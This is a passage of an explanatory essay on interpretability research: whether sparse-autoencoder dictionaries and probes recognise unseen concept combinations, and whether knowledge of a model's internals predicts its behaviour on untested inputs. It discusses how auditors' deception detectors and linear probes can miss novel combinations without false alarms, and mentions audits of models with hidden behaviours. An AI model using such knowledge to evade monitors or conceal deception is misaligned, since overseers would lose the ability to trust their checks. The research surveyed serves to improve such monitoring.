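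$$\binom{1000}{5} = \frac{1000 \times 999 \times 998 \times 997 \times 996}{5 \times 4 \times 3 \times 2 \times 1} \approx 8.25 \times 10^{12}$$

different sets. The Qwen dictionaries learned from 400 million tokens. Even if every token had contained a different set of five, the training data would have covered only about one set in 20,000.

Compositionality means that the meaning of a whole depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made it central to their 1988 critique of neural networks. They observed that anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John", and argued that the neural networks of the time gave no reason to expect this. To understand a new sentence of this kind, a reader has to recognize John, the girl and love, and also know who loves whom. A list of active features could identify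 all three concepts without showing who loves whom.

### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents deception as the direction $(1, 0)$, fiction as $(0, 1)$ and finance as $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that each concept has strength 1 when present. The dictionary's training data contains novels about liars, which produce the activation $(1, 1)$, and novels about bankers, which produce $(0.6, 1.8)$. It contains no examples of real financial fraud, so deception and finance never occur together.

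An ordinary encoder can handle both kinds of novel perfectly. For an activation $(x, y)$, let it compute

$$s_{\text{deception}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(2.5x - 1.5), \quad s_{\text{fiction}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left(\tfrac{2x+y}{3}\right), \quad s_{\text{finance}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(1.25y - 1.25)$$

The strengths of deception, fiction and finance are 1, 1 and 0 for the novel about a liar, and 0, 1 and 1 for the novel about a banker. A real fraud combines deception and finance, so its activation is $(1.6, 0.8)$. The encoder then computes 2.5 for deception, 1.33 for fiction and $-0.25$ for finance, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero. An auditor would see deception and fiction but not finance, and might dismiss the real fraud as fictional.

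The activation $(1.6, 0.8)$ is ambiguous because it equals both deception plus finance and 1.6 times deception plus 0.8 times fiction. One option is to choose the explanation with the smallest total strength. Deception plus finance totals 2.0 and the alternative totals 2.4, so this rule gives the right answer without any earlier example of the pair.

The same rule fails on the novel about a liar. It represents $(1, 1)$ as 0.25 times deception plus 1.25 times finance, for a total of 1.5, when the true total is 2. The finance direction lies between the other two, so two numbers are not enough to distinguish every pair. If the three directions were 120 degrees apart, as in the example from Shi and colleagues, each pair would occupy its own third of the plane and the smallest total would always be right.

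A dictionary can also lack separate directions for the concepts being combined. *Tree SAE* (2026) describes dictionaries that learn one feature for "red triangle" instead of separate features for "red" and "triangle", much as the phishing feature replaced separate features for deception and email. Suppose a dictionary has only the features "red triangle" and "blue square", and the model's directions for the two colors and two shapes are all at right angles to each other. A red square then activates both features at half their usual strength. The reconstruction is an equal mixture of red, blue, triangle and square, which is the closest these two features can get to a red square.

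### Solving each input afresh

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that studies when a short list of measurements is enough to recover a much longer list of unknown numbers. Recovery is possible if most of the unknowns are zero and the measurements are suitable. For a language model, the unknowns are the strengths of its concepts and the measurements are the numbers in an activation.

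The standard approach, per-input sparse coding, keeps the dictionary's directions fixed and searches for the strengths that make

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\|a - s_1 d_1 - \dots - s_F d_F\|^2 + \lambda\,(s_1 + \dots + s_F)$$

as small as possible for one activation $a$. This is nearly the same loss that trains a sparse autoencoder, but here the search starts again for every activation. A common algorithm called FISTA sets all the strengths to zero and then improves them together over 100 to 300 steps. It can activate a feature early on and drop it later if another feature explains the activation better. A sparse autoencoder's encoder has to settle all the strengths in one step, with weights fitted to the combinations in its training data.

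In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues estimate how many numbers an activation must contain for its concepts to be recoverable. If a model has $n$ concepts with random directions, and $k$ are active at once, per-input sparse coding needs roughly $k \ln(n/k)$ numbers per activation. For one million concepts with 100 active, that is about 920. Their experiments required about twice as many as the formula gives, which would be about 1,840 here. A linear readout of the same concepts would need about 20,000. Many models have around 4,096 numbers per activation, enough for sparse coding but not for the linear readout. A real model's directions are not random, so these figures are only a guide.

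### An experiment that withheld combinations

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then tested new combinations of familiar concepts. They made artificial activations using between 50 and 10,000 concepts, each with a known random direction, and singled out one concept. It occurred only with concepts from the first half of the list in the training data, and only with concepts from the second half in the test data. Training examples without the singled-out concept could contain any of the others, so only the combinations in the test data were new.

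For each method, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict from the recovered strengths whether the singled-out concept was stronger than 0.5. Guessing is right about half the time. The classifier was right about 97 percent of the time on the new combinations when the strengths came from per-input sparse coding with the true directions, however many concepts there were. This shows that the activations contained enough information to solve the problem.

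The results were much worse with learned directions. The researchers tried several types of sparse autoencoder and an older method that alternates between solving for every example's strengths and adjusting the directions. With up to 500 concepts, the older method reached 92 percent on the new combinations, compared with 83 percent for a linear probe on the activations. With many more concepts, it fell behind the probe. The sparse autoencoders had no consistent advantage over the probe at any size. With 100 concepts, the older method improved greatly as the number of training examples grew from 100 to 100,000, while the sparse autoencoders improved little and one type got worse.

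To find out which part was failing, the researchers kept each sparse autoencoder's directions and replaced its encoder with per-input sparse coding. This did not consistently improve accuracy on the new combinations. The directions themselves were wrong, and with 5,000 concepts, neither the sparse autoencoders nor the older method found directions close to the true ones. At that size, a ReLU autoencoder activated about 120 features on an input containing 10 concepts, and only about one of the 120 was correct. The researchers conclude that the main obstacle is learning the dictionary rather than using it.

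Adding a layer to the sparse autoencoder's encoder also failed to solve the toy version, which had three concepts in two dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the concepts' strengths almost perfectly for the pairs it had been trained on, but it represented every example of the new pair using one of the old pairs.

Linear probes fail on new combinations in a way that would be hard for an auditor to notice. The researchers analyzed a probe that perfectly detects whether the first of three concepts is stronger than 0.5 when the training data pairs the first with the second and the second with the third. Take directions 120 degrees apart, with the first twice as long as the others. When the first concept meets the third, which has strength $z_3$, the probe raises an alarm only if

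$$z_1 > 0.5 + 0.5\,z_3$$

The third concept effectively raises the threshold for the first. If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probe misses half of the cases it should catch, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent. It raises no false alarms, so an auditor who checked only its alarms would find no errors.

### A better way to learn the directions

Part of the failure with thousands of concepts may come from a shortage of data. The experiment that varied the number of concepts used 5,000 training examples. With 10,000 concepts and 10 active at a time, each concept would have appeared in only about five examples, which is very little data for learning a direction.

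Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, used a million examples and changed the training method. They solved for each input's feature strengths before every update of the directions. They then recalculated the strengths of the active features without the sparsity penalty, because the penalty makes them too small, and discouraged similar directions among features active on the same input. In artificial data with 3,072 to 12,288 concepts, this method recovered both the directions and the strengths almost perfectly. It worked even when some concepts were far more common than others, while sparse autoencoders did much worse under that condition.

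Their results also show that replacing the encoder with per-input sparse coding is worth the extra computation only once the dictionary's directions are good. For a ReLU dictionary with 3,072 good directions, the replacement raised the average correlation between estimated and true strengths from 0.83 to 0.98. For a dictionary with 12,288 directions that were mostly wrong, the correlation rose only from 0.16 to 0.17.

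Choi and colleagues chose about 60 concepts independently for each example and did not withhold any combinations. Almost every complete set was therefore new, but the pairs within it were not. In the smallest dataset with equally common concepts, any two concepts would have occurred together about 380 times. Recovering a new set made of familiar pairs is useful, but easier than recognizing two concepts that have never occurred together. On real vision and language models, where the true directions are unknown, they could show only that their dictionaries varied less between training runs than sparse autoencoders did.

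### When a rule still holds for a new combination

Even with accurate features, an auditor needs a rule that turns them into an alarm. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, proved when a rule that uses only a few features will still work on a different kind of data. Let $f$ be the correct rule and $h$ a rule that fits all the training examples, where each uses at most $k$ of $n$ features. Let $A$ be the set of features that at least one of the two rules uses. Write $D_A$ for the joint distribution of these features in training, meaning how often each combination of their values occurs, and $D'_A$ for the same thing in the test data. If

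$$D'_A = D_A$$

then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, $h$ is wrong on at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of test inputs, provided the number of training examples is at least

$$m = C\,\frac{v + k\log n}{\epsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\epsilon}$$

Here $C$ is a constant and $v$, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the allowed rules are. Features outside $A$ can change in any way. The total number of features matters only through its logarithm, which is about 17 for the 34 million features of the largest Claude dictionary. An auditor could therefore search a huge dictionary for a useful rule without a huge number of labeled examples.

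The condition has to cover the features used by $h$ as well as those used by $f$. Suppose every training photo of a cat or dog has a red pixel in the top left corner. A rule could identify the animal correctly when that pixel is red and give the opposite answer otherwise. It would fit the training data perfectly but be wrong on every photo where the pixel is yellow, even if cats and dogs appeared as often as they did in training.

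The theorem is encouraging for dangers that depend on one concept. If deception is dangerous whatever the subject, and the auditor's rule uses only an accurate deception feature, then combining deception with new subjects doesn't affect the rule. The theorem's condition still requires deception to be about as common as before.

Some dangers consist of a combination of features, as fraud combines deception and finance. Suppose deception and finance each occur in 1 percent of training texts but never together, and that in use each still occurs in 1 percent of texts but always with the other. Each feature is as common as before, but their joint distribution has changed. The rules "raise an alarm if both are present" and "never raise an alarm" give the same results on all the training data and opposite results on every fraud. The theorem gives no reason to expect that training will produce the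 first rule.

Aaronson and colleagues also proved a version for distributions that only partly overlap. It depends on the ratio

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \inf_{E:\,\Pr_{D'_A}[E] \ge \epsilon} \frac{\Pr_{D_A}[E]}{\Pr_{D'_A}[E]}$$

where $E$ is any event that depends on the features in $A$ and has a probability of at least $\epsilon$ in the test data. The smaller this ratio, the more training examples the guarantee requires. If a combination occurs in 1 in 1,000 test inputs but only 1 in 100,000 training inputs, and $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the ratio is at most 0.01 and the guarantee needs at least 100 times as many examples. If the combination never occurs in training, the ratio is zero and no number of examples is enough.

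These results assume the features are known, but a dictionary has to infer them from an activation. Aaronson and colleagues also prove a version for rules that depend on a few directions, which is closer to how probes and encoders work. It requires the readings along those directions to have the same distribution as before. The earlier toy example doesn't meet even this condition. Along the deception direction, the novel about a liar gives a reading of 1, the novel about a banker 0.6 and the real fraud 1.6. A threshold of 0.8 would happen to classify all three correctly, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

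The researchers used US census data to illustrate the value of simple rules. They trained models on data from people in California to predict who earned more than $50,000, then tested them on people in Texas. Accuracy in Texas was highest, at 86.8 percent, when the model used about 100 of the 711 available columns. With about 700 columns, it fell to 77.3 percent, even though accuracy on the California training data rose slightly. The researchers did not check whether the theorem's condition held. Simple rules don't always do better, as Google DeepMind's experiment on harmful prompts showed.

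### Who deceives whom

"The model deceives the supervisor" and "the supervisor deceives the model" contain the same three concepts, but an auditor would respond to them very differently. Zhang and McCoy (2026) point out in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* that adding one direction per concept cannot distinguish such cases, just as adding directions for the numbers 2, 1 and 7 gives the same sum in any order.

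They propose that models represent each word together with its role. Let the words "model" and "supervisor" have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let the roles "deceiver" and "deceived" have the vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ too. Multiplying each number in a word's vector by each number in its role's vector gives a small table, with rows for the words and columns for the roles. The tables for all the pairs are then added together. When the model deceives the supervisor, the result is

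$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

When the supervisor deceives the model, the ones are in the other two corners. Multiplying the table by the vector for "deceiver" recovers the word in that role.

To test this, Zhang and McCoy used sentences such as "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. They trained ordinary sparse autoencoders on six models' representations of the sentences and matched each feature to the pairing of word and role it best fit, such as "actor as subject". Features were more active on a sentence with their matched pairing than on one without it an average of 73 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the model. A dictionary can therefore capture some relations through features for a word in a role. But it needs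 a separate feature for each pairing, and it can't learn one for a pairing that is absent from its training data. For example, a dictionary trained only on examples of supervisors deceiving people might have no feature for a supervisor being deceived.

The models themselves seem to handle new pairings more systematically. Zhang and McCoy fitted their word-and-role formula to three embedding models, leaving out every sentence with any of seven occupations as its subject or any of seven others as its object. On average, the formula explained 95 percent of the variance on those sentences and 97 percent on new sentences with familiar pairings. They did a similar test on small networks that copy or reverse a sequence of six numbers, leaving out one number at each position. When they replaced a network's internal state with the formula's prediction, the network still gave the right output for an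 average of 94 percent of the sequences with a new pairing.

This is good evidence that some models reuse the same representation of a word in a new role, as the argument for abstract features requires. It is not evidence that a dictionary would detect the new pairing, because the formula predicted the activation from the words and roles, whereas a dictionary has to find the words and roles from the activation. The sentences were also new only to the formula, since the models had probably been trained on plenty of text in which those occupations were subjects and objects. The researchers did not repeat the test on large language models, where the formula explained only 64 to 74 percent of the variance even on familiar pairings.

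### Tests on images and ordinary text

In *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations*, El Harzli, Wallner and colleagues (2026) had some success with the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. They chose the concepts in advance, such as hair colors, poses and places, and gave each its own ten numbers. They then trained a dictionary to rebuild the generator's internal representations of about 1,500 prompts from these numbers. Some combinations never appeared in the prompts, such as people with both blond hair and blue eyes in certain scenes.

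The researchers took the representation of a brown-haired, blue-eyed person in one of those scenes, replaced the numbers for brown hair with those for blond hair, and passed the result to the generator. They inspected more than 50 images, and the hair color changed correctly in all of them. El Harzli and colleagues caution that hair color may be an easy case and that the edits sometimes changed other parts of the picture. The researchers also specified the combination they wanted the dictionary to produce, so the experiment did not test whether it could recognize a combination nobody had specified, which is what an auditor needs. Stable Diffusion had surely been trained on pictures of blond people with blue eyes, so the combination was new only to the dictionary.

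There is little direct evidence for language models. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tried per-input sparse coding on Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, but they didn't withhold any combinations because, they explain, no public benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts in natural text. On eight text classification tasks with Gemma, their dictionary had an average accuracy of 95.8 percent, compared with 95.6 percent for a probe on the activations and 94.6 percent for a sparse autoencoder. Per-input sparse coding is therefore practical with a dictionary of 16,384 features, but it is unknown whether it handles new combinations better in a real language model.

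In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) ran a simpler test on ordinary phrases. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should add features without removing those for the shovel. Large enough dictionaries behaved roughly this way on artificial data with known concepts. The researchers then put up to five suitable adjectives before each of 200 nouns in sentences like "This is a shovel" and recorded which features were active on the noun.

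Adding adjectives typically deactivated 20 to 60 percent of the features active on the noun alone, and more adjectives deactivated more features. The pattern was similar in models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne reported an average overlap of 0.63 between English sentences and their paraphrases, which means that about 23 percent of the features changed if both versions activate equally many. The comparison is rough because the models and layers differ, but adding an adjective seems to change which features are active at least as much as rewording a whole sentence.

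Absorption explains at most part of this, because Matryoshka dictionaries, which are meant to reduce absorption, lost features in much the same way. Bolik and colleagues also doubt that interference between overlapping directions can account for so many losses. Most of the lost features that had been active in earlier layers had readings on the noun that were close to zero rather than strongly negative, so the adjective had not simply pushed them down. In the middle layers, about 60 percent of the lost features had been active at an earlier layer. The model may already have used the information by the time it reaches a given layer, so an auditor who reads only that layer could miss a concept that was visible a few layers before.

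The experiment does not show how often a dictionary misses the concept that matters. The researchers counted every feature on the noun, including any that respond to grammar or to the preceding word, and such features should change when an adjective appears. The lost features were also slightly harder to label than the ones that remained. "Yellow shovel" is hardly a new combination, since the dictionaries' training data probably contained many such phrases. For a stricter test, researchers could remove every passage that combines two chosen concepts from the training text, train a dictionary on the rest, and then check whether the features for both concepts are active when the concepts occur together.

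## Can knowledge of a model's internals predict its behavior on untested inputs?

A deception feature can be active both when a model is about to deceive someone and when it is summarizing a novel that involves deception, so predictions of behavior based on the feature need to be tested separately.

In a fair test, the analyst must make the prediction before anyone runs the model on the new input, because a known result is easy to explain. The prediction must also be better than one based on behavior alone. Suppose 90 of 100 models can handle an unfamiliar kind of question. An analyst who predicts success for all of them will be right 90 percent of the time without looking inside any. In the audits of models with hidden behaviors, a dictionary added little to what ordinary conversation revealed.

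Researchers seldom test whether knowledge of a model's internals can predict its behavior on inputs they haven't tried. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* that researchers more often change something inside a model, as in steering, and predict the effect of that change.

### Simplified descriptions that failed on new data

One early test had discouraging results. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete strings of nested brackets. The strings used 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. To close a bracket correctly, a model has to find the most recent one still open. It does this with an attention head, a component that determines how much each token draws on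 the tokens before it.

Analysts often study an attention head by simplifying it. Friedman and colleagues recorded the numbers a head used to compare tokens in 1,000 training strings, then restricted the head to the few directions along which those numbers varied most. With only four directions, the simplified model gave nearly the same answers as the original on familiar bracket structures. On unfamiliar structures, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often gave a different answer. An analyst relying on the simplified model would therefore have predicted failures that did not happen. Testing the original on a few new structures would have shown that it handled them well.

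Another simplification, which made the head attend only to the token with the highest attention score, had the opposite fault. The simplified model matched the original except on strings nested more deeply than any in training, where it did slightly better. An analyst using it would have overestimated the original model's performance on those strings.

The same problem appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java programs. Friedman and colleagues simplified one attention head at a time and compared the simplified model with the original on characters the original had predicted correctly. For the most sensitive head, the two agreed on 75 percent of characters in repeated names in Java, but on as few as 61 percent in programming languages the model hadn't been trained on. Deeper nesting within Java caused no noticeable gap, perhaps because human-written code contains other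 clues about which bracket comes next.

Like feature dictionaries, the simplifications based on directions came from a sample of familiar data. Friedman and colleagues suggest that such a simplification can leave out a direction that varies little on that data, even though the model needs it on new data. Google DeepMind's later experiment on harmful prompts fits this explanation, because the dictionary had discarded information that hardly mattered on familiar prompts but did matter on unfamiliar ones.

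### Which of two rules will a model follow?

Li and colleagues tried to predict only which of two general rules a model would follow on new inputs, rather than each answer it would give.

They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither, so a model could learn either rule and get every label right. The table also includes a third rule, which depends only on whether the first bracket is an opening one.

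| String | In training data? | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First-bracket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Yes | True | True | True |
| `((()` | Yes | False | False | True |
| `())(` | No | True | False | True |
| `)(` | No | True | False | False |

All 270 models were at least 99 percent accurate on familiar kinds of string. The researchers then tested them on 1,000 strings that had as many opening as closing brackets, but in the wrong order. On these, 66 models followed the counting rule perfectly, and 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90 percent of the time. Another 18 used the first-bracket rule, although they did not rely on it for familiar strings, where it often gives the wrong label. Li and colleagues suspect that these 18 models learned the rule early in training and later suppressed it only on familiar strings. More testing on familiar strings could not have separated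 these groups.

To predict a model's rule, the researchers looked at its attention heads while it processed familiar strings. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$. Position $j$ violates the nesting rule if

$$c(j) > o(j)$$

In the familiar string `())(((`, only the third bracket is a violation. An attention head tracks violations if it gives them either more attention than the other positions or less. For example, it might give 0.6 of its attention to the third bracket and 0.08 to each of the other five.

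The researchers predicted that a model would follow the nesting rule if at least one head tracked violations in 80 percent or more of the relevant familiar strings. They tested this on the 180 models with two or three layers. Of the models with such a head, 96 percent followed the rule on most of the new strings. But only 68 percent of the models that followed the rule had a detectable head of this kind, so the method missed the rest.

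They also compared this method with two others on models held out from the fitting. One used general attention statistics, such as the largest share of attention that any token received. The other used only the training settings (number of layers, number of heads and strength of the penalty on large weights). The table gives each method's AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Basis for the prediction | New models, familiar settings | New models, new settings |
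|---|---|---|
| Heads that track violations | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models with familiar settings, the settings alone were a better predictor of a model's rule than the internals alone. The internals still added information, because among models with the same number of layers and the same penalty, those with a head that tracked violations tended to follow the nesting rule more closely. When the combination of settings was new, the settings were little better than guessing, but the internals were still useful. New combinations may be the more realistic case, since developers often change how they train their next model.

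Anyone who had thought of the three rules could still have found the answer faster by running each model on strings like `())(` and `)(`. The researchers also had to know the nesting rule to look for heads that track violations of it. The general attention statistics didn't require this, but fitting them took 150 models whose behavior on the new strings was already known. So the experiment shows that a model's internals on familiar inputs can reveal how it will treat unfamiliar ones, but not that an analyst could discover a rule nobody had considered.

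### A warning sign that doesn't cause the behavior

Li and colleagues tested whether heads that track violations predict the nesting rule because they carry it out. They forced every head to spread its attention equally over all earlier tokens, which erases any attention pattern.

The effect depended on the type of head. In models with heads that always gave more attention to violations, erasing the pattern weakened the nesting rule, as expected. Other heads attended to violations only when the last bracket was a violation, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions. In models whose heads did this on the new strings, erasing the pattern strengthened the nesting rule. These heads were about as good a sign of the nesting rule as the first type, even though they weakened it.

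This reversal appeared only when the researchers classified heads by their behavior on the new strings. When they classified heads by their behavior on familiar strings, erasing attention tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. A likely reason is that a quarter of the heads of the second type switched to attending to violations on the new strings. So a description of what a head does on familiar data can be wrong on new data, even if the prediction based on it is right.

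Erasing attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percent on average, and the effects on familiar and new strings were only weakly related. An analyst who tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention hardly mattered. Li and colleagues think the models may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones.

If a deception feature worked like this, a developer who switched it off might change nothing or make the deception worse.

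The researchers repeated the prediction with 79 larger transformers that turn statements into questions. Given "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", a model that correctly moves the main verb's auxiliary produces "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?", while a model that moves the first auxiliary begins with "Doesn't". Both rules fit the training sentences. Of the models with a head that attended to the main auxiliary, 76 percent used the correct rule on new sentences, and these made up 85 percent of all the models that used it. By these figures, about 53 of the 79 models used the correct rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67 percent of the time, and looking inside improved on that only modestly. Erasing the attention of these heads barely changed the models' behavior.

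### Is the model's answer correct?

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict whether a language model's answers would be correct after changes to the language, format or wording of a task. They worked mainly with an ordinary language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

Both methods start from a mechanism that researchers have already found on familiar inputs. In one task, the model completes sentences like "When Anna and Ben went to the shop, Ben gave a drink to". The answer is Anna, the first of the two names. A known part of the model's activations records whether the answer is the first name or the second.

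The first method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the model has computed this position properly for a new sentence. It copies the relevant part of the activations into runs on $k$ familiar sentences that the model completed correctly. If the copied position is "first", a familiar sentence about Clara and David should now end with "Clara". The score is the share of runs that end as the known mechanism predicts:

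$$f = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i = y_i^{*}\,]$$

Here $y_i$ is the output of run $i$, $y_i^{*}$ is the predicted output, and the bracket equals 1 when the two outputs match and 0 otherwise. If nine of ten runs match, the score is 0.9. A high score suggests that the model processed the new sentence with its usual mechanism, so its answer is probably right.

The second method, value probing, avoids the extra runs. It trains a classifier on familiar sentences to read the position from the activations, then uses the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the classifier gives "first" a probability of 0.98, the model's answer is probably right. If it gives 0.55, the model may not represent the position clearly.

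Huang and colleagues tested these methods on five tasks, with two kinds of change to each. They compared the results with those of earlier methods, which used either the model's confidence (the probability it gave to its answer) or linear probes trained to recognize correct answers. Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten tests, and its average AUC was 13.84 percent higher than that of the earlier methods. For instance, it scored 0.997 when the names in the sentences came from another language, compared with 0.767 for the model's confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token. Value probing usually did worse than counterfactual simulation.

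The advantage depended on how well researchers understood the task. The questions in a multiple-choice exam that ranged from abstract algebra to international law shared little beyond their format, so the known mechanism explained only a small part of how the model answered them. When the researchers added distracting text to the exam, counterfactual simulation scored 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the model's confidence. On an instruction-following task with longer prompts, the model's confidence did better, scoring 0.93 compared with 0.86 for counterfactual simulation.

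These results meet the second requirement of a fair test, because internals usually predict better than the model's confidence, which comes from its outputs alone. They don't meet the first, because the method reads activations that exist only after the model has run on the new input. A user could use the method to identify answers to distrust without knowing the correct ones, which isn't possible with a behavioral test. But a developer couldn't use it to learn in advance which changes would cause problems. The researchers found those changes by behavioral testing, and chose ones that lowered the model's accuracy.

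### Measuring how unfamiliar an input is

A feature dictionary can also show that an input is unlike its training data, which might warn of errors. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, reasoned that a dictionary should reconstruct such an input badly, need unusually many features, or both. They combined the two signs in one score. With $a$ for the activation, $\hat{a}$ for its reconstruction and $s_i$ for the strength of feature $i$, it is

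$$F(a) = \frac{\|a-\hat{a}\|^2}{m} + \sum_i s_i \log\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}$$

Here $m$ is the median reconstruction error on the dictionary's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of that data on which feature $i$ was active. A feature active half the time adds nothing to the score, while one active on 1 token in 1,000 adds about 6.9 for each unit of strength.

The researchers' cleanest test used a small model trained only on simple stories without typos. Putting a typo in every word raised the number of different features active in a story by almost 30 percent. Adding typos to exam questions caused a similar rise in Llama 3.1 8B, and typos in 5 percent of the words cut its accuracy from 66.7 to 51.0 percent.

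The number of features rose as accuracy fell, but that rise doesn't show what the model will answer. The behavioral test measured the loss of accuracy directly, and it also worked on GPT-5-thinking-nano, whose internals the researchers could not see. That model's accuracy fell from 91.3 to 86.5 percent with the same share of typos. The score might be more useful for identifying inputs on which an analyst shouldn't trust the dictionary's labels, since it can be computed without knowing the correct answers.

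### A mechanism that suggested a misleading input

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines in fixed-width text, and used the mechanism they found to design an input that should mislead the model. Suppose each line has room for 60 characters, the current line has 55, and the next word is "aluminum". The word needs eight characters and only five remain, so the model should start a new line.

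The researchers used a crosscoder, a dictionary that here covered several layers of one model, to trace the decision to break a line. Several attention heads together estimate how many characters have passed since the last line break. Other heads compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the room left. Features late in the model combine that estimate with the length of the next word. One of these features activates when the word would not fit and raises the probability of a line break.

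Gurnee and colleagues then looked at the counting heads in other kinds of text. These heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but in files that list changes to computer code, they attended to the symbols "@@" instead. These symbols separate sections of the file, so they can be a sensible place to start counting. The heads' attention to "@@" suggested that the symbols might disturb the count in ordinary prose, where they don't separate sections.

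The prediction was right. The researchers inserted "@@" into a passage that should have broken before "aluminum", without changing the length of the line. The counting heads attended to the "@@", and the insertion disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Inserting "@@" also made the model misjudge lengths when a prompt explicitly asked it to compare them.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* tested 180 pairs of characters to see whether any odd insertion would do this. Most pairs had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely prediction. A few caused serious disruption, and most of these looked like code or separators. Pairs that diverted more of the counting heads' attention also tended to disrupt the prediction more.

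A behavioral test could have found the same weakness. The 95 standard printable keyboard characters form 9,025 ordered pairs, so a computer could try them all. But a tester would first have to think of inserting pairs of symbols into a line-breaking task, which is one of many possible tests. Knowing the mechanism gave the researchers a reason to try one particular pair, but they found most of the disruptive pairs by testing.

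Bricken and colleagues had earlier used features to find a misleading cue, which then fooled their classifiers. In both studies, researchers used the model's internals to decide what to test, but they still needed a behavioral test to confirm the idea.

### Proofs about every possible input

A mathematical proof could cover untested inputs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues proved minimum accuracy levels for one-layer transformers that pick the largest number in a list.

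The simplest proof is to try every list. A computer can check all $64^4$ (about 17 million) lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, but each extra number multiplies the total by 64, so checking every list soon becomes impractical. Knowledge of the mechanism can shorten the proof. If the model always attends far more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to, one argument can cover a huge group of lists.

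Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the model worked, and a more accurate understanding gave better guarantees. The main difficulty was small errors with no apparent pattern. Suppose ten parts of a model each differ from their description by up to 0.1. The errors may mostly cancel, but a proof that can't show this has to allow for a total error of 1.0. If the right answer's score is only 0.8 above the next highest, the proof fails even though the model may always be correct.

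Such a guarantee covers every list, including kinds that a random test might not sample. But these models were small enough to test on every possible list, so the proofs did not reveal behavior that testing would have missed. A model as large as Claude has far more parts in which errors could accumulate.

### A blind test on stronger models

None of these cases combines learned dictionary features, a frontier model and a forecast made before anyone knew the result. The line-breaking study comes closest. Its researchers used dictionary features to find a mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, and then predicted the effect of an unusual input. But they based the prediction on observing attention heads rather than on feature labels, and Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models. The same team also made and checked the prediction.

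*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for a 2026 competition, which builds on a contest for AI systems that solve olympiad-level mathematics problems. Each entry receives a problem, a model that solves it and a type of change to the problem, and has to predict whether the model will fail on most of the changed versions.

One sample problem concerns a triangle with given side lengths. The organizers wrote a short program that calculates the answer for other side lengths, so they can generate many versions and check whether the model still solves them. The hidden test uses 30 unpublished problems and at least eight models, or about 240 cases. One track includes the strongest models from the earlier contest, and another is limited to models below 10 billion parameters, partly to make sparse autoencoders practical.

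The organizers tried two simple methods on one model with 8 billion parameters. A probe on the activations at the last token of the input was right 58 percent of the time, and a classifier based on signs of the model's confidence while it reasoned was right 69 percent of the time. Guessing would be right half the time. The sample was small enough that the difference between the two methods could be due to chance.

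The final ranking of the Fields Model Initiative's *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* was due on December 1, 2026, but no results seem to have appeared by December 5. The challenge's website lists a workshop for December 11. A winning score alone would not show that a model's internals improve predictions, because entries may also use token probabilities and other information from the model's outputs. The organizers would have to compare the best entries that use internals with the best that use only outputs.
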